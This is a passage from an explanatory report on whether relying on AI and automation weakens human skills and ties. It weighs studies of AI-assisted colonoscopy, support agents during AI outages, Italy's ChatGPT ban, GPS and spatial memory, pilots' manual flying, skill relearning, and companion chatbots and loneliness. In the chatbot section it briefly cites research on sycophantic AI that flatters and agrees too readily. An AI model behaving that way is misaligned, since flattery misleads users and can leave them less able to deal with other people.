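| Norway, 7 less experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The oddest result here is that the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI. In an earlier randomised trial, the same AI had raised detection by about a fifth, so doctors who had kept their skills and were seeing similar patients should have found adenomas in about 34%. Instead, they did no better with the AI than they had done without it that autumn. Forgetting what an adenoma looks like is an unlikely explanation, since the AI points adenomas out. The doctors may have become less careful about bringing every fold of the bowel into view,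 which the AI can't correct, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The patients may have differed between the two periods, which could explain some of the result. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the result barely changed, but they had no record of why 37% of the patients had come. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) thinks some differences between the groups probably remain. Zhou also points out that the study has no figures for withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends drawing the camera back. A doctor who had started to hurry would have found less with or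 without the AI.

The fall was also very uneven. One centre dropped from 39.7% to about 28%, while another went from 21.7% to about 21%. The two centres that started highest fell furthest, which would be expected if their earlier figures were partly luck. The five women among the 19 doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4% and account for about two-thirds of the total shortfall. Their drop may have more to do with where they worked than with their sex, but either way the average describes few of the doctors well.

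### Why the two studies might disagree

The Norwegian measure did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed the kind of loss that the Polish one detected. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (the larger or more abnormal ones, which are likelier to become cancer) stayed level at about 6 per 100 examinations. So if the doctors lost any skill, it was mostly at finding small, early growths. AI also helps most with these growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which the gain from AI was concentrated in adenomas under 10 millimetres.

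Both results could therefore be right. It is unclear how much the Polish loss would matter to patients, because the tiniest polyps seldom turn into cancer.

Pedersen and colleagues put more weight on a different explanation. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. This is closer to a lapse in effort than a loss of skill, and it might last only as long as the doctors expect to use AI again soon. If so, a hospital could undo the damage by switching the AI off, and the fourth condition for self-entrenching reliance, slow or costly recovery, would not be met.

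A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors also alternated between working with and without it. Over three years, their detection rate without AI didn't decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand got better, and the weaker ones showed no clear change. This suggests that alternating isn't enough by itself to cause the decline seen in the Polish study.

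The Japanese result also has a weakness. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients they examined without AI but only 0.7% of those they examined with it, even though Okumura and colleagues had matched the two groups. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. That is plausible, since the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across and doctors can see cancers that size without AI. But differences that more than double the cancer rate could also hide a drop of a few percentage points in adenoma detection. Doctors could also have improved through experience over the three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

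### How much loss a null result allows

There was no significant change in Norway, but a real decline is possible. For the six experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a slight improvement to a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall.

By a rough calculation, a study needs about 820 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 in each to detect a fall half that size. After AI use ended, the experienced Norwegian doctors did 1,045 examinations and the less experienced ones did 476. Pedersen and colleagues had based their planned sample size on a 5-point rise with AI, and they say the last phase may have been too small.

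The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost entirely because the better detectors did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. Three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in that phase, and all three had started below the group's average. If every doctor had kept the same detection rate as before, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues accounted for this in their statistical model and found practically no change.

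The doctors' patients had changed too. Fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15%, down from 26%), and people with the disease rarely have polyps that count. The patients were also older, and older people have more polyps. Both changes make a doctor's results look better, so they could have hidden a small loss. The model's estimate for the last phase doesn't adjust for either change, because Pedersen and colleagues included in their fuller analysis only factors that had shown some effect on their own.

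It is also unclear whether the experienced Norwegians relied on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some of them disliked it and paid it little attention. People can't lose much skill by using a tool they ignore, so the study is weaker evidence about AI that doctors do rely on.

### Doctors who trained with AI

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better unaided than doctors who had trained without it. This is evidence against the concern that trainees who use AI might never gain the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. The study compared three Polish endoscopists from each group, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did alone and unaided after qualifying. The AI-trained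 doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook, more often (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

Orzeszko and colleagues think the trainees learned to look more slowly from the AI's frequent alerts. The AI-trained doctors did take about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though withdrawal time was missing for 38% of the examinations. The explanation is sensible, and it would mean that working with the AI taught the trainees a good habit more than it made them dependent.

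The study has 6,000 patients, but the relevant sample size is its six doctors. Before they had AI, the seven less experienced Norwegians ranged from 22% to 46%. If Polish trainees vary even roughly as much, two groups of three chosen at random would often differ by 5 percentage points. The result is a good reason to run a larger study, but not to redesign a training programme.

Larger trials have tested AI with trainees. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an October 2026 analysis that combines such trials, concludes that AI helps trainees find more adenomas while it is on. The trials don't show how using AI affects trainees' later performance without it because, as the analysis notes, none of them tested for this.

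The results for the less experienced Norwegians come closest to such a test. They were no better at finding polyps unaided in their last phase than in their first, which was on average 17 months earlier. This could be never-skilling, or they could already have made most of their progress. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work in which trainees stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, and most of a doctor's progress may come before that. Telling these explanations apart would have required a second group that practised for the same 17 months without AI.

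### Customer-support agents when the AI went down

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) used accidental outages of an AI system to test whether 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm had learned from the AI or had only relied on it. The system normally suggested replies as agents typed to customers. In one outage, on 10 September 2020, an engineer at the AI company crashed the system while running a test, and the agents had to reply without suggestions.

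The AI raised the number of problems that agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 36% among the least skilled fifth. During outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, agents who had been using the AI still finished their chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before it was introduced. Agents were hardly any faster in an outage after one month of use, but clearly faster after three. Only those who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start showed this gain. The heaviest users were therefore the best able to work without the AI, which is the opposite of what the first condition predicts.

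Taken literally, though, these figures mean that the agents were faster with the AI off than with it on, since the saving in normal times was only 10% to 15%. It's more likely that outages coincided with easier chats, or that the estimates are inaccurate because outages were rare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn of both possibilities. They also had to use chat length because they had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem. A chat may be short because the agent knew the answer or because the customer gave up.

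Even so, these agents differ from the Turkish students who asked a chatbot for the answer, probably because the agents still did more of the work themselves. On average, they followed 38% of the suggestions. They wrote the rest of their messages themselves and immediately saw how a customer responded to a new phrase.

The agents followed more of the suggestions over time. Among the third who had been most reluctant, the share followed rose by more than half in five months. The outages suggest that the agents' skills were growing too, and if so, rising use doesn't show that reliance is entrenching itself. The best agents are a more worrying case, because they took up the suggestions as quickly as everyone else even though the quality of their chats slipped slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that good agents may be tempted to use an adequate ready-made reply instead of writing a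 better one. It would be useful to know how such agents write after several years of this, but *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba, leaves long-run learning and deskilling to future research.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 and let it return at the end of the month. The ban is very useful to researchers because it removed the tool from a whole country at once, regardless of who was good at working without it.

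*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports a brief drop in new software releases after Italy banned ChatGPT. The drop was among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. On a normal day, about 2.4% of them published a release, and for two working days after the ban about half as many did. Their overall activity showed no clear change. People often overstate this finding by saying that the ban halved the output of Italian programmers.

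Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with one that reaches a rather different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covers more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compares the four working days after the ban with the same days a week earlier. Experienced Italian programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. But less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their output also rose.

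The likely reason is that ChatGPT wasn't yet very good at programming. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. A beginner might spend an afternoon on a bad suggestion that an expert would have rejected. A ban today probably wouldn't have the same result, because models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

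The ban came too early to show whether using ChatGPT had weakened people's skills. ChatGPT had been out for about four months, which is little time to forget how to program, and other AI tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant, stayed available throughout. The study roughly measures how much people lost by giving up ChatGPT soon after they began using it, and that loss was small. There are also tentative signs that more Italians began using software that gets around internet blocks, which suggests that some people wanted ChatGPT back even though they lost little without it.

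### How long recovery takes

A before-and-after comparison can show that people's unaided work changed, but it can't separate the effect of the AI from that of other events around the same time, such as the suspension of a screening programme. Researchers usually address this by following similar people who didn't get the AI, or didn't lose it, over the same months. Kreitmeir and Raschky used French, Austrian and Spanish programmers as the comparison group, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used agents who got the AI later than others. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study had a comparison group.

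Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in random order. These would deal with most of the doubts about patients. They would need careful planning, though, because researchers usually design crossover trials to stop one period from affecting the next, and here they would need to measure that effect.

Large trials of AI in medicine often don't measure unaided skill. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. This is a very good result for patients, but it also means that the radiologists practised much less, and the trial's published results can't show how well they would now read scans alone.

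Recovery is even harder to study. Pedersen and colleagues combined all the examinations after the AI's removal into one figure for each group. In that figure, a doctor who did badly for three weeks and then recovered could look much the same as one who never got worse. Researchers tracking recovery month by month would need about 820 examinations a month to have a good chance of detecting a loss as large as the Polish one. The four Polish centres together did 648 unassisted examinations in three months.

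The outages at the software firm ended within hours, and the study of the Italian ban covers four working days. Both periods show how people cope at first but are far too short to show how long they would need to return to their previous level.

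## Longer evidence from satellite navigation and flight automation

Drivers have used satellite navigation for more than twenty years, and since the 1980s airline pilots have flown with computers that steer along a programmed route. That is long enough for skills to fade. Several researchers have tested what people could still do without these tools, but they have rarely followed up to see whether the skills came back.

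### Fifty drivers in two mazes

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35 in Montreal. They interviewed each driver to estimate lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested the drivers in two virtual mazes without guidance, though one driver had time for only one maze.

In one maze, twelve paths led from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and a pond in the distance. Drivers saw two neighbouring paths at a time and learned which one hid an object. They could remember where the object was (a little to the right of the pyramids) or learn a rule (on seeing the pyramids, go left). Dahmani and Bohbot then paired each path with its other neighbour. Drivers who knew where the objects were could still find them, while those who had learned a rule tended to go the wrong way.

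Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first round of new pairs. In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks and afterwards drew poorer maps. The correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS experience accounted for roughly 4% to 7% of the differences between drivers on each measure. It was not clearly related to how quickly they learned either maze.

About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Dahmani and Bohbot hadn't planned a follow-up, and many of the others had moved away or couldn't be reached. Among the 13, those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to have worse changes in map drawing (a correlation of −0.52) and in the second round of new pairs (−0.68). With so few people, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from −0.10 to −0.91. Change in the first round was not related to GPS use, which reverses the original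 result, where GPS experience was related to the first round but not the second. The correlations also don't show that anyone got worse, since they would appear even if light users had improved and heavy users had stayed the same.

People who get lost easily may just use GPS more. To check, Dahmani and Bohbot asked drivers to rate their own sense of direction. Heavier users didn't rate themselves any worse, so Dahmani and Bohbot think it more likely that GPS use caused the decline. But the drivers judged themselves poorly. Their ratings had no clear relationship with their results in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did slightly worse on the new pairs. A driver who often got lost but blamed the road signs could use GPS heavily and do badly in the mazes without giving themselves a low rating. In the follow-up, the check rules out almost nothing, because the correlation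 between GPS use and changes in self-rating could be anywhere from −0.92 to 0.98.

Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from their study. Krakauer, however, counts it as strong support for his claim that opaque tools weaken the abilities of even skilled users.

The mazes tested how well people learn a new place, whereas the driver with the spare navigation unit had forgotten streets she once knew. If she could still learn a city as well as ever, a few weekends of practice would bring those streets back, but practice would achieve less if GPS weakens that ability. The finding therefore matters for recovery as much as for the original loss, though unfortunately the evidence is very thin.

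### Taxi drivers, and the studies taken together

Taxi drivers with decades of practice ought to be better protected than most people against the effects of relying on navigation aids. In *How Do In-Car Navigation Aids Impair Expert Navigators' Spatial Learning Ability?*, Ying, Dong and Fabrikant (2024) tested 24 men who had driven taxis in Beijing for about 21 years on average. Eleven used navigation only when they didn't know the way, if at all, and averaged 1.7 hours a day. The other thirteen preferred to keep it on and averaged 5.5 hours. All of the drivers watched videos of drives through Modena, Italy, and took memory tests.

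The heavy users recognised fewer scenes, 66% compared with 77% on one route and 79% compared with 90% on the other. Eye-tracking showed no difference in how the two groups looked at the road, but brain recordings suggested that the heavy users worked harder to take it in.

The study by Ying and colleagues is too small to support their conclusion that navigation aids impair memory for landmarks but not for routes. They drew that conclusion because the difference on the route test could have been due to chance. But heavy users scored 75% on one route and 78% on the other, compared with 84% and 89% for the other group, and these gaps were nearly as large as those for scenes. The heavy users were also four years older on average, and nobody had tested either group before they had navigation aids.

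Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. GPS use had a small negative correlation with knowledge of the surroundings (−0.18) and with self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). It had no clear relationship with wayfinding, or getting to places. But eight of the nine wayfinding experiments tested people while they had a GPS device, so that result provides little evidence about how well people navigate without one.

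The negative correlation between GPS use and knowledge of the surroundings is also weaker evidence of harm than it appears. All five studies that compared people by how much they chose to use GPS, or to look at it, found that heavier users knew less. Of the six experiments that gave GPS to some people and not to others, two found that it harmed knowledge, two found some benefit and two found no difference. This pattern is consistent with poor navigators choosing to use GPS more. But most of the experiments lasted for a single outing, so they can't rule out slow damage. The exception followed people over three months of GPS use and found no effect on their wayfinding or their sense of where things were, although Miola and colleagues judge it to have a high risk of bias.

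Later findings are more mixed. Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant (2026), in *Habitual Use of Navigation Systems Impairs Spatial Learning Depending on Navigation Strategy*, had 45 pedestrians repeat two routes on three days, either with a mobile map or by following an experimenter. Habitual users of navigation systems learned less about the overall layout of the area, but only when they used the map. If years of use had weakened a general ability, the habitual users who followed the experimenter should have learned less too. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, heavier GPS users rated their sense of direction lower but didn't navigate measurably worse. They may have been protected by learning to find their way long before they owned a GPS unit, but it is equally possible that GPS does little harm to anyone.

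### What a map leaves behind

People also come to rely on maps, yet few worry that road atlases ruined anyone's sense of direction. Unlike satellite navigation, a map leaves the user to work out where she is, match the paper to what she can see and decide where to turn. Afterwards she has some idea of how the places lie in relation to one another, so she can think of another way round if a road is closed.

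Turn-by-turn directions make those decisions for her. At best she remembers a list of actions, such as left at the church and second right after the bridge, which doesn't help once she is off the route. According to Dahmani and Bohbot, knowledge of a layout depends on the hippocampus, while memory for a sequence of turns depends on the caudate nucleus, which is also involved in habits. Krakauer's transparency measure is meant to quantify the same difference.

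In one experiment reviewed by Miola and colleagues, people with GPS made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or a compass, but learned less about the layout. In a 2019 experiment, people using GPS took longer and strayed more often than people with a paper map, and the two groups did not differ in how well they judged directions afterwards. So using a map doesn't always teach people more than using GPS, and someone who stares at a map without looking up may learn as little as someone following spoken directions.

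Directions can also teach people more than they usually do. Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that GPS instructions should mention landmarks, and in *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems* (2017), people guided by altered instructions learned about their surroundings without trying to.

The harm from this reliance depends on where the device fails. Inuit travellers traditionally find their way by the wind, the shape of snowdrifts and the stars. Dahmani and Bohbot point out that a GPS screen shows a straight line whether or not the ground is safe, and that a breakdown can kill someone who relies on the device too heavily. In most cities, the same breakdown causes an hour's delay and some embarrassment.

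### Pilots who could still steer

Automation has taken over some flying skills more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and calculates what to do at each point along it.

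The pilots mostly flew well with the autopilot off. Even when they also lost the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, they strayed from only 1 of 48 assigned courses during arrival. Some of their skills were rusty, particularly holding the right speed while climbing away from an abandoned landing.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune in a radio beacon and reach it, so they hadn't forgotten how the equipment worked. But they had trouble keeping track of the flight. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven were miles off in judging where to abandon the landing, and three went below the minimum safe height. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Casner told Inside Science, a news service, that a pilot without automation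 has to "build that picture, rely on it, and update it".

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five didn't check it against the other altimeters, and all five drifted from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Designers meant automation to give pilots more time to follow the flight's progress, but Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that it could leave operators less prepared when they were needed.

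However, nobody had given these pilots the same test before they began using flight computers, so they may always have made some of the errors. The simulator test was also harder than a normal flight, because the co-pilot had been told not to point out mistakes. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that partly makes up for the missing earlier test. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their ability to handle the controls but became much worse at remembering procedures, following the aircraft's position and recognising faults. Lambiotte cites a 2020 study by Volz and Dorneich as evidence that automating flight planning, which is almost entirely mental work, has a similar effect on the skills it replaces.

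Pilots who use automation are still supposed to monitor the computer, which might keep their minds in practice. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose thoughts wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots who had stopped following the computer closely had lost more skill. But the wandering and the errors happened in the same simulator session, so the pilots may just have been distracted that day. If so, they need to concentrate, rather than practise to recover lost skills.

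### Practice by order

Aviation authorities decided long ago that pilots shouldn't judge for themselves how much practice they need. Under the American rules, as Casner and colleagues describe them, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly alone by sight in clear weather. Pilots may not fly on instruments, which demands more thought, after six months without practice.

Those rules deal with pilots who don't fly enough, but automation lets pilots fly constantly while doing little of the flying by hand. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. An FAA rule in force since March 2019 also requires airline pilots to train in manually flown departures and arrivals and in coping with unreliable airspeed, the failure that most of the pilots in the simulator couldn't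 handle.

When pilots choose what to practise, they tend to work mainly on steering, the skill they are least likely to forget. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two also switched off the flight director, and none practised navigating by radio beacons. Official training can also fail to help. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better in the simulator, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

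Aviation also shows some sign of a loop. Krakauer cites accounts of pilots who seldom fly by hand, lose confidence and then prefer the automation, which gives them even less practice. This is the third condition for self-entrenching reliance, and he rates the evidence for it as moderate and indirect. Compulsory practice interrupts the loop because pilots must fly by hand even when they would rather not.

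The US Navy went further and restored a fallback it had dropped. In celestial navigation, an officer uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, notes the exact time, and uses an almanac to calculate a line on which the ship must lie. Two or three such lines cross at the ship's position. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching the subject in the late 1990s, when GPS made it seem a waste of time, and resumed in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack GPS.

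The new students had never learned celestial navigation, so the Navy was correcting never-skilling. It could do so because merchant officers still learned the skill, publishers still printed almanacs and sextants were still for sale. The Navy also had a reason to act that few individuals have, and an admiral can order a thousand people to learn something they will probably never need. The driver with the spare navigation unit has to give up her own weekends to practise. Even for the Navy, a short course doesn't make anyone fluent, and an officer who learned the calculations at 20 and never took another sighting may not be able to navigate this way reliably at 35.

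### How fast skills fade and how fast they return

Krakauer takes his rates of skill loss from a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 studies. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training and about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A loss of that size would put an average person below about 92% of those who had just finished training. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones. Krakauer fitted curves to the results and estimates that half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for mental skills and 106 days for physical ones.

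The figure for a full year is less certain than the figures for a few weeks. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 457 reports about skills with a physical component, notes that earlier reviews had few studies to work with and that most of those studies covered short gaps. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* also finds more loss with longer gaps and greater mental demands.

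A loss measured in standard deviations also doesn't show how much skill is left. If newly trained people average 80 out of 100 and most score between 70 and 90, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations lowers the average to about 66. If their scores are bunched more tightly, the same loss might lower it only to 73. Neither figure is close to zero, which is what several of the mathematical models predict for people who delegate everything.

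A low score doesn't mean that the skill has gone for good, either. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his memory experiments in 1885 with himself as the only subject, memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later measured how long he needed to learn them again. He expressed the result as the share of time saved:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{\text{time to learn} - \text{time to relearn}}{\text{time to learn}}$$

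When Hermann Ebbinghaus relearned lists of syllables after a day, he needed about a third less time than he had taken to learn them originally. After a month he still needed about a fifth less, even for lists he could no longer recite. A later theory of forgetting, which Krakauer draws on, explains this by distinguishing how well a memory is stored from how easily someone can retrieve it. Disuse makes a memory hard to retrieve long before it destroys what is stored. An unaided test measures only what a person can retrieve that day, so it can make a skill look lost when a week of practice would restore much of it.

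Experts who stop practicing a skill keep a head start in relearning it, and this is the most serious empirical problem for claims that reliance on AI is irreversible. Anyone arguing for permanent loss in individuals has to explain why relying on AI would remove that head start when ordinary disuse doesn't.

Relearning a job can take a long time even when it is faster than learning it the first time. Someone who first took three years to learn a job needs about 29 months to relearn it if she saves a fifth of that time, and about seven months if she saves four-fifths. Experienced professionals probably save a larger share than Ebbinghaus did with nonsense syllables, since they learned their work more thoroughly and it has some meaning to them. But even seven months is too long for an employer who needs the work done within days, and people who never learned the skill have no earlier learning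 to shorten the process.

The navigation and aviation studies can't narrow this range. Dahmani and Bohbot didn't retest their heavy users after six months without GPS, and Casner and colleagues didn't retest their pilots after a week of practice. Either retest would have tested reversibility more directly than measuring the loss again.

### From cockpits to AI

An analyst who reads an AI's draft report is in a similar position to a pilot watching a flight computer. She is supposed to follow its reasoning, and she has little to do as long as it is right. If her skills fade as pilots' do, she will keep routine skills, such as formatting a table, longer than the ability to keep the whole argument in mind and notice when a figure can't be right.

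The analyst also has less protection than a pilot. Regulators require pilots to prove their skills in a simulator, but nobody requires an analyst to write a report unaided every six months. Most of the pilots in Casner's study had learned to navigate before a computer did it for them, while a new analyst may never have written a report unaided. A driver who takes a wrong turn usually finds out within minutes, but an analyst may not learn for a year that a forecast was wrong, or may never learn why.

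A satnav also takes over only one skill. A driver who has forgotten the streets can still study a map, ask a colleague or plan a practice route. Someone who gives most of her reading, writing and planning to AI may be neglecting the skills she would use to relearn anything else. However, AI can teach, which a satnav hardly does. Results from AI tutors suggest that an analyst who wanted her skills back could get a good deal of help from the same kind of system she relied on while losing them.

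Whether a programmer would want her lost skills back depends partly on how much the work has changed. The positions of the stars barely changed between the late 1990s and 2015, so the Navy could have taught celestial navigation from its old textbooks. If a programmer stopped writing code for that long, much of what she knew would be about languages and tools that few people still used.

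## Emotional support from chatbots and the loss of human ties

Someone who wants to relearn a skill can start alone, but someone who wants a friend back needs the friend to agree.

Suppose a nurse has always rung her sister after a bad night shift. Her sister is asleep at four in the morning, so the nurse starts telling a chatbot about it instead. By the time her sister is up, the nurse has said what she wanted to say, and three calls a week become one a month. Her sister hears less from her and also says less about her own troubles. The chatbot never interrupts or takes the patient's side, so the nurse gets out of practice at talking to someone who does. A year later the chatbot is her easiest source of comfort, because if she rang her sister she would first have to explain why she had called so little.

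Her story meets all four conditions for self-entrenching reliance. Using the chatbot has weakened the tie, and she would need the tie to do without the chatbot. The weaker the tie gets, the more attractive the chatbot becomes, and repairing the tie is awkward enough to put off.

The claim that people lose practice at dealing with others has the least evidence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, suggest that people who get used to a constantly available listener may find the give and take of human relationships more tiring. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite a study by Lujain Ibrahim and others, who found that sycophantic AI, which flatters and agrees too readily, makes dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. These feelings might put people off company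 without making them any worse at dealing with others.

Human ties can also weaken when people ask chatbots, rather than each other, for practical help. Asking someone for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet sometimes turns into a conversation. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues cite, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. If AI is pushing people apart, much of the effect may therefore come from messages about other subjects.

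Friends also find other things to do. Suppose the nurse has let five friendships lapse and writes to all five, and each friend has a 40% chance of taking it up again. She has a 92% chance of getting at least one friend back, but on average she gets only two. If her friends have meanwhile found chatbots of their own and the chance is 20%, she gets one back on average, and a third of the time she gets none. Zhang and colleagues note that when a user turns to a chatbot, her friends and family lose her company too.

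### People who were lonely already

A man who has just moved to a city where he knows nobody has no friendships there for a chatbot to weaken. If he talks to one every night, a survey will record him as a lonely heavy user, just as it would the nurse. His risk is closer to never-skilling, because he may never meet anyone there.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to find out whether social chatbot use comes before loneliness or after it. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who used chatbots more for social purposes later felt lonelier. On a broader and steadier measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but heavier use did not clearly lead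 people to feel less connected.

The evidence that isolated people turn to chatbots and the evidence that they then become more isolated come from different measures, and the second effect does not appear on the broader measure. The findings therefore do not clearly form a loop. Folk and Dunn also warn that their analysis was exploratory. It supports the third condition, that a weaker fallback leads to more use, better than it supports the first.

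Finnish researchers compared the Reddit posts of people who used Replika, a companion app, with those of similar people who didn't. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had started using them during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Someone whose marriage is ending would probably write sadder posts even without the app, and the comparison can't fully account for break-ups the researchers don't know about.

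The effects may also be worse for people who are already isolated. ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) describes a Stanford study of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented personas. In the study, relationships with these personas seemed to reinforce loneliness mainly among users with few social contacts.

### Relief, and some real gains

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person and better than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each session. Users underestimated how much the app would help, so they weren't just reporting what they had expected to feel.

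The other person in that comparison was a stranger, so it doesn't show how an app compares with a sister. In a review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) points out that the relief also didn't build up from one session to the next. The nurse could truthfully report feeling better after every conversation for a year while her calls to her sister dwindled.

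Some people end up with more human contact, or at least feel readier for it. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that people in the Finnish interviews practised difficult conversations with a chatbot before having them with, for example, a supervisor. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 18% used AI companions to practise social interaction. He also describes a six-week trial in which students given a wellness chatbot felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students without it. For these users, the chatbot may strengthen the fallback, which is the reverse of the first condition.

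Less encouragingly, a third of the teenagers said they had taken a serious matter to an AI companion instead of to a person. That might be sensible for a fourteen-year-old with an unkind family, but it might also mean that another teenager makes one fewer attempt to tell a friend something hard.

De Freitas also cites a study in which 3% of Replika users credited the app with helping to prevent their suicide. People can be wrong about what kept them alive, but if even a few were right, the benefit would outweigh many lapsed friendships. A suicidal person who finds that the app helps has good reason to use it now, even if it harms her social life later.

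### A month of personal conversations

The largest trial to measure human contact took place in France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. By the end, the chatbot group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a report for Fortune, adds that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group spent less time each week with friends and family in person. The chatbot group nevertheless found the conversations pleasant.

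The dinners are useful evidence because a person can count them, while her answer to a question about loneliness may depend on her mood that day. But a trial with more than 12,000 people can detect a change far too small for any of them to notice, so we can't judge how much the change matters from its direction alone.

The control group also had no task. Someone who has to examine her personal life every evening for a month might end up sadder even if she used a diary instead of a chatbot. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, which would make someone less inclined to go out. If he's right, the problem is partly what people talk about, and the same person might do better using the chatbot to plan a dinner.

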